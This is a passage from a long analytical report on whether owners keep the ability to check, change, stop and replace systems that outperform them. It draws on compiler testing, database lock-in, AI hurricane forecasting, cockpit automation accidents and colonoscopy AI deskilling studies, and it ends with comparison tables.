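FICO still sets the timetable for its price changes. It plans to introduce new pricing options, including a subscription, on 1 January 2027. On 25 November the Mortgage Collaborative, a network of independent lenders, sent a letter asking it to wait until at least April. The group said that many lenders did not yet know what they would pay or which options their resellers would offer, and that they could not safely update and test their systems over the holidays. FICO replied that the letter was based on misunderstandings, that the new prices include no fee for completed loans, and that resellers set the final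 price for lenders. Sexton (2026), in *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time*, reports that the group wants an answer by 9 December.

A lender that finds FICO's terms unacceptable can now switch to VantageScore for loans it sells to Fannie and Freddie, which it could not do a year ago. It must still buy credit reports from Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, because both scores are calculated from the bureaus' data. Those three companies also own VantageScore, and Equifax has promised its $1 price for only one more year.

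## Why do compilers and databases usually leave their users in control?

A lender can compare a credit score with its own loan results, but a programmer sees much less of what a compiler does with her code. The compiler deletes, merges and reorders her instructions. The result usually runs faster than anything she could have written by hand, but few programmers could follow it. People rarely describe programmers as having lost control, although by Bainbridge's reasoning they should be in trouble, because they depend on a machine that outperforms them at a job they no longer practise.

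A compiler first splits the program's text into words and symbols and checks them against the grammar of the language. It then translates the program into an intermediate form, a list of simple operations. An optimiser rearranges these operations to make the program run faster, and the last stage turns them into instructions for a particular processor.

Suppose a program adds up one row of a table that the computer stores column by column, with 100 numbers in each column. The number in row I and column J is at position I + 100 × J, so a literal translation needs a multiplication for every number. A good programmer notices that each number in the row is 100 places after the previous one, and adds 100 instead of multiplying. IBM's first FORTRAN compiler, released in 1957, could do this too.

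### Programmers who did not believe it

In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, John Backus (1981) recalled that programmers strongly doubted his project. Earlier systems of this kind had slowed computers by a factor of five or ten, while their promoters credited them with almost human understanding. Few of the IBM customers Backus's team visited in late 1954 and early 1955 believed that a compiler could produce efficient code. The team also spent more than two years promising to finish in about six months.

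The doubts faded once the compiler worked, partly because programming and debugging made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. By the autumn of 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the about 66 IBM 704 computers in use. The compiler's output had astonished even the team, who saw changes they "would not have thought to make". But the people who had written each part could still explain what it had done.

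These early users had no rival compiler and no published standard, but they could still write code by hand, and IBM gave each site a complete listing of the compiler. When a customer reported a fault, Backus's team sent a correction to every site. An article quoted in *Anecdotal Fortran*, a forum discussion, dates the first work on rival compilers to 1960 and a common definition of the language to 1964. So users probably had another compiler to switch to before most of them had forgotten how to write code by hand.

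### What protects a compiler's users?

A published standard gives users a specification that no single supplier controls. But the 1999 standard for the C language lists 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as adding 1 to the largest whole number a variable can hold, for which a compiler may do anything. Compilers use this freedom to make programs faster, sometimes with surprising results. A routine tidy-up of Google's Native Client software introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler then turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

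A standard also covers only the language. Old COBOL programs rest on a standard language too, but it doesn't define a bank's overdraft rules.

A standard helps users more when several teams have built compilers from it, because anyone can then compare how the compilers behave. Yang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), using Csmith, a tool that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the output. If two versions printed 17 and a third printed 18, the compiler that produced the third was probably wrong.

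Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 compiler development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A version of GCC supplied with the Ubuntu operating system compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 so that it returned true.

Majority voting fails if the compilers make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found many shared errors in an earlier experiment with separately written versions of a program. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggested that the errors differ because most of them occur in work on the intermediate form, which varies greatly between compilers. If each of three compilers is independently wrong about one program in 10,000, two of them will be wrong about the same program only about three times in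 100 million.

Most programmers never run such tests, but they benefit from them because researchers test the same compilers and publish what they find. Subpostmasters had no such help, since Fujitsu kept the records of Horizon's faults.

Programmers can also test their own programs, but tests may miss a miscompilation, in which the compiler silently produces wrong code, if it affects only a rare case. If they suspect the optimiser, they can switch it off for one file and accept slower code. This fallback is useful but incomplete, because 23 of the bugs that Csmith found in GCC and in LLVM, the compiler project behind Clang, appeared even with the optimiser off.

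Users are also protected because they keep their source code. They can run a different compiler on the same code without moving any accounts or customer records. How easily this works depends on how they wrote the code. John Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, quotes a warning from George Necula, who built a tool for analysing C. Necula found that the programmers behind Linux and Windows NT had expected compilers to change to suit their code. A program written that way is partly tied to one compiler, whatever the standard allows.

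Finally, someone has to fix the errors. When Yang and colleagues reported bugs to the LLVM team, it often fixed them within hours, and usually within a week. Commercial suppliers were much less receptive to researchers who weren't paying customers and might bring them bad publicity.

In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Justin Lebar (2026) describes finding bugs in the compilers of two graphics chip makers, Nvidia and AMD. In about ten days he collected some 80 programs that Nvidia's compiler, ptxas, translated wrongly, although some probably shared a cause. He found bugs in AMD's compiler at roughly the same rate. AMD had fixed five of them by the time he wrote, and because its code is open, he could apply the fixes at once or write his own. Nvidia keeps its code closed, so its users can check the compiler for bugs but have to wait for Nvidia to fix them.

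### Compiler testing in 2026

AI has made bugs much faster to find. In January 2026 Lebar spent a few weeks testing one part of LLVM with random programs and found five bugs. In May he had AI agents, 50 at a time, read LLVM's code. They reported hundreds of plausible bugs in an afternoon, at a cost of more than $10,000. Many were minor, and the agents were sometimes wrong. But one bug split a write to memory that had to happen in a single step. Lebar estimated that such an error would corrupt data 1 per cent of the time and otherwise do no harm.

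Developers can also catch bugs before anyone uses the code. *Archer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that examined proposed changes to LLVM for two months. The reviewer reported 51 bugs, mostly miscompilations, and developers had fixed 33 of them. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) applied Csmith's method to the main compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and found 25 miscompilation bugs, 17 of them before the faulty code reached production.

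These results do not mean that compilers usually mistranslate ordinary programs. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with a million random programs, the rate of wrong code in LLVM fell from 7.5 per cent in its worst version to 0.0002 per cent in the newest, released in 2010. Some of that improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith itself had found, so other kinds of test might have shown less progress.

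Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert, a compiler whose author had mathematically proved much of it correct. They found errors only outside the proved core. In about six years of processor time, they found no case in which the version then in development produced wrong code.

### Could a compiler mislead its users?

All these bugs were accidents, but somebody could also tamper with a compiler deliberately. In a well-known lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could be altered to add harmful code to the programs it built, including new copies of itself. Reading the source code of the compiler and the programs would not reveal the tampering.

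In his 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler proved that a second compiler can expose such tampering. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains how to check a compiler that its makers normally build with itself. The owner first builds it from source with an unrelated compiler. Because a different compiler produced it, the new copy contains different instructions, but it should do the same job. The owner then uses this copy to compile the same source code again. The result should match the original compiler bit for bit, and if it doesn't, the owner has reason to investigate.

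An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to escape detection, without knowing which second compiler the owner will pick. The second compiler can be slow or expensive, because the owner needs it only for the check. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted one.

A match shows that the source code describes the compiler accurately, but somebody still has to read that code. In 2016, Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler points out that his method would not typically have caught this. The method also requires the compiler's source code, so an ordinary customer can't apply it to a closed compiler.

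### Databases are harder to leave

Programs usually retrieve records from a database using SQL, which also has a published standard. A simple request for all customers in Leeds will work on Oracle's database, Microsoft's or PostgreSQL, which is free and open source. But a database also holds the owner's data, and each supplier adds features that its rivals lack.

Some of these features are easy to replace. Oracle's function nvl supplies a value where a record has none, as does the standard function coalesce. *Yes, from Oracle to Postgres* (2017) describes a programmer who found this change easy but had to rewrite queries that used Oracle's old notation for combining tables.

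Stored procedures, which are programs that an owner keeps inside the database, are a bigger obstacle. Oracle has its own language for them, PL/SQL. A Russian railway application described in *How I stopped worrying and migrated more than 150 PL/SQL procedures* held only 50 gigabytes of data but had more than 60,000 lines of PL/SQL, written over more than 12 years. At 100 lines a day, one person would need 600 working days, or nearly three years, to convert and test the code. The owner moved the application to PostgreSQL in 2019. Almost two years later it was working well, according to Anatoly Anfinogenov in *Migration from Oracle PL/SQL to Postgres pl/pgSQL*.

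A large service can also leave its database if it can spare the engineers. *Yandex.Mail success story* (Vladimir Borodin, 2016) describes how one of Russia's biggest email services moved from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The service had more than 200 million users, about 300 terabytes of data besides the messages themselves, and 250,000 transactions a second. The move took several years and presumably required engineers' time more than anything else.

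Germany's federal government mostly stayed with its database suppliers. Deloitte's *Analyse der Abhängigkeit der Öffentlichen Verwaltung von Datenbankprodukten* (2021), a study for the interior ministry, found that 55 per cent of the government's databases came from Oracle and 24 per cent from Microsoft. Many applications were so closely tied to their databases that moving them could be disproportionately expensive and risky. Staff mainly knew the products they already used, and the government's bargaining position had weakened. Deloitte expected the cost of switching to keep rising.

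The ministry was looking for this problem, since it had commissioned the study as part of a campaign for greater independence from suppliers. But Deloitte also reported successful moves, including by the French gendarmerie and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, so public bodies could leave, at least for some of their systems.

Staying can also be expensive. In November 2025 Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, agreed to pay Oracle £898,537.50 for urgent fixes and security updates to old database versions that were out of normal support. It awarded the contract without a competition because only Oracle could supply the fixes and updates, according to Network Rail's *Oracle provide Market Driven Support* (2025).

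A German public body gave a similar reason on TED, the EU's procurement site, for buying a platform directly from Oracle. It said there was no reasonable alternative, but it had already ruled out most competitors by deciding to keep its Oracle databases, which the new platform had to run.

### When is a second supplier enough?

A programmer who doesn't know how compilers work is largely protected if she can use a rival compiler, because her instructions are in the source code and the language standard defines most of what they mean. A second compiler doesn't help if she doesn't understand the source code. If Knight Capital had built its order router with two compilers, both versions would have sent the same disastrous orders. Stored procedures combine the two problems because they express the owner's rules in a supplier's language, so moving them requires someone who understands both the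 rules and the language.

Comparing compilers also depends on somebody's understanding, though not necessarily the user's. Regehr tested a C compiler that AI agents had written in two weeks for about $20,000, a cost reported in Slashdot's *Sixteen AI Agents Built a C Compiler From Scratch*. In an earlier test, the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs generated by Csmith. Regehr had another AI model fix 11 bugs, without trying to understand the compiler himself. The compiler then passed about 200,000 random tests from Csmith and as many from a second tool.

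With no failures in 200,000 tests, the true error rate for programs of that kind is probably below about 1.5 in 100,000. The tests provide little evidence about features of C that the tools don't use. The model could also get the right answers from GCC and LLVM, which have developers who understand them. Comparing two compilers that nobody understood could still reveal mistakes, but it would be harder to tell which compiler was right.

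An owner that never uses a rival product can also lose the ability to switch to it, as its programmers come to rely on features that only their current supplier offers. Building the software with a second compiler every week would reveal where it depends on such features while they were still easy to remove. An owner could likewise run its tests regularly on a second database, although it would have to write every stored procedure twice or do without them.

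## Do forecasters, pilots and doctors keep control of systems that outperform them?

Unlike programmers, who rarely build their software with a second compiler, hurricane forecasters compare rival models every six hours. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) has relied on computer models for decades, and its forecasts have become far more accurate as the models have improved. Since 2025 it has also used a model from Google DeepMind that often predicts a storm's path better than its own forecasters do. Pilots and doctors also work with systems that outperform them at some tasks, and some have had problems doing so.

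People can lose control of a system that outperforms them by losing the skill to do the work without it, the authority to reject its output, or the ability to switch it off and carry on. For example, a doctor can have full authority over a diagnosis but have become worse at making one alone, while a pilot can fly well by hand but not know which switch disconnects a faulty system.

### How forecasters combine and score models

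While a storm is active, the NHC forecasts its position and wind speed for eight times, up to five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the models NHC forecasters consult. Dynamical models solve the physical equations that govern the atmosphere. Statistical models rely on how earlier storms behaved. AI models also learn from past data, but they use much more of it and can pick up more complicated patterns.

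The largest dynamical models are too slow for the schedule. The American global model's noon run is ready at about 4 p.m., an hour after the NHC has to publish. Forecasters therefore take the previous run and shift it to start from the storm's current position.

They also blend models into a consensus, which in its simplest form is an average. If *n* models have errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the typical error of the average is

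σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If four models are each typically off by 60 miles, their average is typically off by 30 miles when their errors are unrelated, but by 47 miles when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A new model that is no better than the others can therefore improve a blend if it makes different errors. HCCA, one of the NHC's best blends, weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its known biases.

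After the season, the NHC compares every forecast with the storm's "best track", its reconstructed path. It also works out how much better each forecast was than a simple baseline that knows the storm's current motion and how past storms moved, but nothing about today's atmosphere:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The NHC's two-day forecasts in the Atlantic in 2025 were off by an average of 53.4 nautical miles and the baseline by 190.6, a skill of 72 per cent. The baseline also helps show whether a good year was partly luck. The NHC set several accuracy records in the eastern Pacific that year, but the baseline was also more accurate than usual there, so the storms were probably easier to predict.

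Scores can also show that a model is good at one task and bad at another. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025, but its forecasts of their strength were less accurate than the historical average. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the previous year's storms, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

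The NHC can score its own forecast and every model's forecast against the same storm, because a hurricane does not respond to forecasts. Lenders and retailers lack this advantage. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and Zalando had to block its managers' overrides at random to measure the value of those overrides.

The NHC could therefore try AI models without giving up anything. It began using them alongside the older models in late June 2025. In 2026, after a season of scored forecasts, it added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus blends, as the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, explained in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

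### What forecasters add

In 2024 the National Hurricane Center's forecasts of storms' paths still beat every individual model, according to its *NHC Verification Report Preview*. In 2025 they no longer beat every one. The table gives average errors for 2025 in nautical miles, from figures published by Cangialosi and colleagues.

| Forecast for | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
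|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 3 days ahead | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days ahead | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 18 per cent smaller than the NHC's, although Cangialosi and colleagues call its lead there slight. The five-day figures are less certain because they come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same few storms.

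DeepMind's lead has since grown. Through 6 September 2026, its five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30 per cent more accurate than the NHC's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to figures WPLG Local 10 took from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that, a month later, conventional models first showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly showed it heading for the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

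Forecasters have done better at predicting how strong a storm will become. DeepMind's model has matched but not beaten them on wind speed in 2026. The forecasters' clearest success is with rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots in a day. The National Hurricane Center's slides *What the Models Are Telling Us* report that the center beat "just about all" of the models on such cases in the Atlantic in 2025. Forecasters also predicted how far a storm's winds would extend better than the consensus did from 2023 to 2025, but most of that period came before the AI models.

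Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. A model's predicted path can swing from one run to the next, and officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. The NHC therefore moves its forecast gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecast jumped around before settling on a more easterly path. Franklin thought the NHC had found the right path sooner.

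A program could keep forecasts steady by averaging a model's last few runs. Forecasters add something only if they are better than such a program at telling a real shift from a passing one. Franklin's judgement about Lowell suggests that they sometimes are, but it concerns a single storm.

Brown argues that the specialist is now "more important than ever", because an algorithm does not look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's structure. The NHC's forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues credit the extra observations, such as those from aircraft. But the same observations go into the models, so the higher accuracy doesn't show how much the forecasters contribute.

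### Would control survive if forecasters added no accuracy?

The NHC aims to warn people in time, and it doesn't need to outperform its models to do that. If DeepMind's model were better on every measure, the NHC could warn people more reliably by following it. The NHC would still decide when to issue a warning and how much accuracy to trade for steadier forecasts.

The NHC could also switch the model off, and it knows roughly how much accuracy it would lose. In 2025 the three-day Atlantic forecasts from HCCA, which did not yet include DeepMind's model, were off by 87.4 nautical miles, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind's. If Google withdrew its model, the NHC could go back to forecasts with errors about 30 per cent larger. It also uses AI models from the European centre and the US National Weather Service.

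This fallback depends on somebody paying for the older models. Brown points out that physics-based models produced the baseline used to train the AI models. If weather agencies stopped maintaining the physics-based models because the AI models were more accurate, forecasters would lose their main alternative, and developers might lose a source of training data.

The forecasters' skill is harder to assess. They get plenty of practice at comparing models, but they have not had to forecast without any for decades. If one model keeps outperforming the others, they have good reason to spend less time on the rest, as in Aghion and Tirole's account of the boss and the well-informed subordinate. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening, and less than two full seasons would be a short time to see it.

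The NHC could find out whether its forecasters' judgement still helps by scoring the forecasts in which they depart from the best model. Suppose they make 100 large departures in a season, of which 40 reduce the error by 50 miles and 60 increase it by 50 miles. The average departure adds 10 miles to the error, so they should depart less often. But if most of the 40 came just after an aircraft had flown into the storm, they would also know to trust their judgement more at those times.

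Even an average of zero would not make the forecasters useless, because a model may fail badly on a rare kind of storm. But a forecaster who is wrong on most ordinary days will find it hard to persuade anyone that today is the exception, and a season's scores may include no such storm. The NHC is well protected against a model that gradually gets worse, because the scores would show the decline within weeks, but it is less well protected against a first failure.

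### Which flying skills fade

Pilots have to take over at much shorter notice than forecasters. Bainbridge warned that people who only watch a machine would lose the skills they need when it fails. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA with 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

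Casner and colleagues varied how much automation the pilots could use. In ordinary flight, the pilots used the autopilot. In a harder condition, they moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director, a display that shows which movements to make. In the hardest condition, they had neither aid and relied on their basic instruments.

The 16 pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well. When they approached the runway without either aid, they missed only 3 of 48 speed targets by more than ten knots and none of the altitude targets by more than 300 feet. Only two of them said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids off. Skills that people learn thoroughly seem to last, as Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found in 1971 when they retested pilots after four months without flying.

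The pilots did much worse at the mental side of flying. Casner and colleagues switched off the computer that normally tracks the plane along its route, and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts. Almost all could still operate the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. None had been practising this kind of navigation. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of where the plane is was "flat-out intellectual work".

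The pilots also had to deal with failed instruments, without the usual computer warnings. When all the airspeed readings became false, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

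Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the habit of thinking ahead. That fits the results, but a pilot who is generally less attentive might do worse on both measures without having lost any skill.

The study also tested each pilot only once, so it shows that these pilots navigated poorly without the computer but not how well they did 20 years earlier. The evidence of decline comes from their reports of thorough early training and from the contrast between their poor navigation and their good handling of the controls. Practice did not clearly help with failed instruments either, since pilots who said they sometimes practised such problems did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect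 that the pilots' airlines rehearsed only a few familiar failures.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speeds, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against a stall. According to the French investigators' final report in 2012, the false readings lasted less than a minute. But the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the plane climbed, then stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

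These pilots had complete authority over the plane, and the automation had switched itself off, but they did not understand what was happening. The investigators noted that the crew had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the computer then treated its data as invalid, and it started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action.

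Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had trouble stopping the automation. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to make the plane handle like older 737s when its nose was unusually high. It pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but each time it started again after a few seconds. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. It had developed the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Pilots could therefore switch MCAS off, but they had never heard of it and had to work out when they needed to do so.

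By the time of the second crash, in March 2019, Boeing had told pilots about the switch. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used it to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn it. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

MCAS is a poor example of superior software, since outperforming pilots was not the reason for installing it. One of Boeing's aims was to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators. The case is better evidence of what happens when owners cannot check their software, because airlines could not train their crews to handle a program they did not know was on their planes.

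Regulators responded to the two problems differently. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Later that year it issued a rule that required simulator training in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeeds, with a deadline of March 2019. The rule was partly a response to Air France 447, but Congress had also ordered changes to pilot training after another 2009 crash, near Buffalo, New York, in which the captain pulled the nose up as the plane approached a stall.

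Before letting the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, the FAA required Boeing to change the MCAS software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once each time the nose rose too high, and never pushed the nose down harder than a pilot could pull it up. The FAA also required every pilot to train in a simulator before flying the plane.

The stall training covers much of what went wrong over the Atlantic, but it does less to maintain the navigation skills that Casner's pilots had mostly stopped using. Pilots who rehearse the same few emergencies every year may also learn the exercises without getting better at diagnosing unexpected failures. An airline could check for this by testing each crew on an unannounced failure.

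### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor decides what to remove and can switch the system off. This makes colonoscopy a good place to look at whether doctors lose skill even when they keep their authority over the system.

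*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. For a separate trial, the clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after. It left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

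Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 per cent, when working without it. This fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result had surprised him, and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

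But the clinics also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no record of how long they took. Detection also fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, so part of the drop could be a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

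Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found on their own a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI made up for only half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, in which case some of the apparent loss of skill was not real.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori later described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for stricter trials. Across 20 randomised trials, detection was 8.1 percentage points higher with AI. If AI does erode doctors' skills, some of that gap could have arisen because the doctors in the comparison groups had got used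 to AI and did worse without it.

### Did later studies find the same thing?

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because this measure did not require a laboratory result. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

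| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The less experienced doctors' final rate was higher, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

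Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks might look less actively on a day without them, but recover once the AI is gone for good. The problem would then be more habit than lost skill.

The Norwegian and Polish results are also less contradictory than they look. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian study therefore makes a large loss less likely but cannot rule one out.

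A Japanese study fits less well with the idea that doctors' skill falls while they use AI. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years as they did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better at it in the colonoscopies they did without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a small harmful effect of AI.

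Trainees could be affected differently, because they might never acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better on later quality measures than those who trained without it. That is encouraging, but the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

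In a letter responding to that study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They thought this shift was safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. They proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it.

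For such records to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a clinic would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. A doctor who does ten a week would take more than a year and a half to do 820, so a clinic would have to pool its doctors' results and might miss one doctor's decline.

Doctors who practise on patients without the AI would also miss more adenomas, if the AI works as well as it did in the trials. It raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points, so without it they would miss every adenoma in about 81 more patients per 1,000. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recorded examinations, searching the video for adenomas that had already been removed.

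## Which features predict that control will be lost?

A clinic can switch off its colonoscopy AI and carry on working, but TSB could not switch off its new platform, and the Post Office still can't leave Horizon. The table below compares sixteen owners on the four abilities. It describes each owner at the time of its worst trouble, or in ordinary use if it had none. The entries are this report's judgements, and some are guesses because evidence is lacking. For example, there is no record of anyone trying to replace Zalando's pricing software. The table omits the airline's fare program and cockpit navigation because too little is known about how their owners could stop or replace them.

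| Owner and software | Check | Change | Stop | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car lender, own credit score | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Programmers, open-source compilers | yes | yes | part | yes |
| Zalando, pricing | yes | yes | yes | part |
| Hurricane Center, forecast models | yes | part | yes | yes |
| Zillow, home offers | part | yes | yes | part |
| Commonwealth Bank, new core system | part | yes | part | part |
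| Hotels, price recommendations | part | part | yes | part |
| Landlords, RealPage | part | part | part | part |
| Clinics, colonoscopy AI | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Public bodies, databases with stored procedures | yes | part | no | part |
| Banks, old COBOL systems | part | part | no | part |
| Benefits agencies, old systems | part | no | no | part |
| Mortgage lenders, Classic FICO before 2025 | yes | no | no | no |
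| TSB, new platform in 2018 | no | part | no | no |
| Airlines, MCAS | no | no | part | no |
| Post Office, Horizon | no | part | no | no |

Eight features might explain these results. Each is worded so that "yes" favours the owner:

- Check: the owner has an independent check on the output.
- Known: there is a specification, and people who understand the system.
- Spare: an alternative is ready to use.
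- Undo: the owner can reverse a change or a wrong decision.
- Time: people have time to intervene before serious harm.
- Few jobs: the system carries few functions.
- Evidence: the owner can get evidence of errors without relying on the supplier.
- Redress: people harmed by errors can get them corrected.

A dash means that errors fall mainly on the owner, or that too little is known.

| Software | Abilities lost | Check | Known | Spare | Undo | Time | Few jobs | Evidence | Redress |
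|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car lender's score | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Open compilers | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Zalando | 0 | yes | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Forecast models | 0 | yes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Zillow Offers | 0 | part | yes | part | no | part | yes | yes | – |
| Commonwealth Bank | 0 | part | yes | part | part | yes | no | part | yes |
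| Hotels | 0 | part | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| RealPage | 0 | part | no | part | part | yes | yes | no | part |
| Colonoscopy AI | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | no |
| Databases | 1 | yes | part | part | yes | yes | no | part | – |
| Old bank code | 1 | part | no | no | part | part | no | yes | yes |
| Old benefits systems | 2 | part | no | no | part | yes | no | part | part |
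| Classic FICO | 3 | yes | part | no | part | yes | no | part | part |
| TSB | 3 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| MCAS | 3 | no | no | part | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Horizon | 3 | no | no | no | part | yes | no | no | no |

### What separates the groups

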